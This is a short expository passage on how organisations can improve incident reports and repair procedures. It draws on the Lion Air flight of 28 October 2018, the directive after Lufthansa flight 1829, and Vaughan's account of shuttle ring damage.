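Reports can be poor for reasons other than fear. The captain who saved the Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018 filed a report but left out the use of the cut-out switches. A report form could include direct questions about which steps the crew skipped, what they did instead and what they believed at the time.

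Once a report shows that a procedure does not fit, the organisation has to repair it. The directive that followed Lufthansa flight 1829 did this, so the next crew with frozen vanes would not have to improvise. However, *Bending The Rules* notes that changes after incidents almost always make procedures more complicated, adding checks that people may later find redundant and skip. A good repair may therefore remove a step, or explain when it does not apply.

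Vaughan's account shows why someone outside the team should review the reports. The shuttle engineers examined each damaged ring carefully, but compared the damage with what they had already accepted. An outside reviewer could compare it with the original design, which allowed none. The reviewer could also count how often crews use an emergency permission for the same reason. If a plant departs from the same limit three times in a year, it can no longer treat the departures as exceptions, because the limit is probably wrong or the operators have stopped respecting it.
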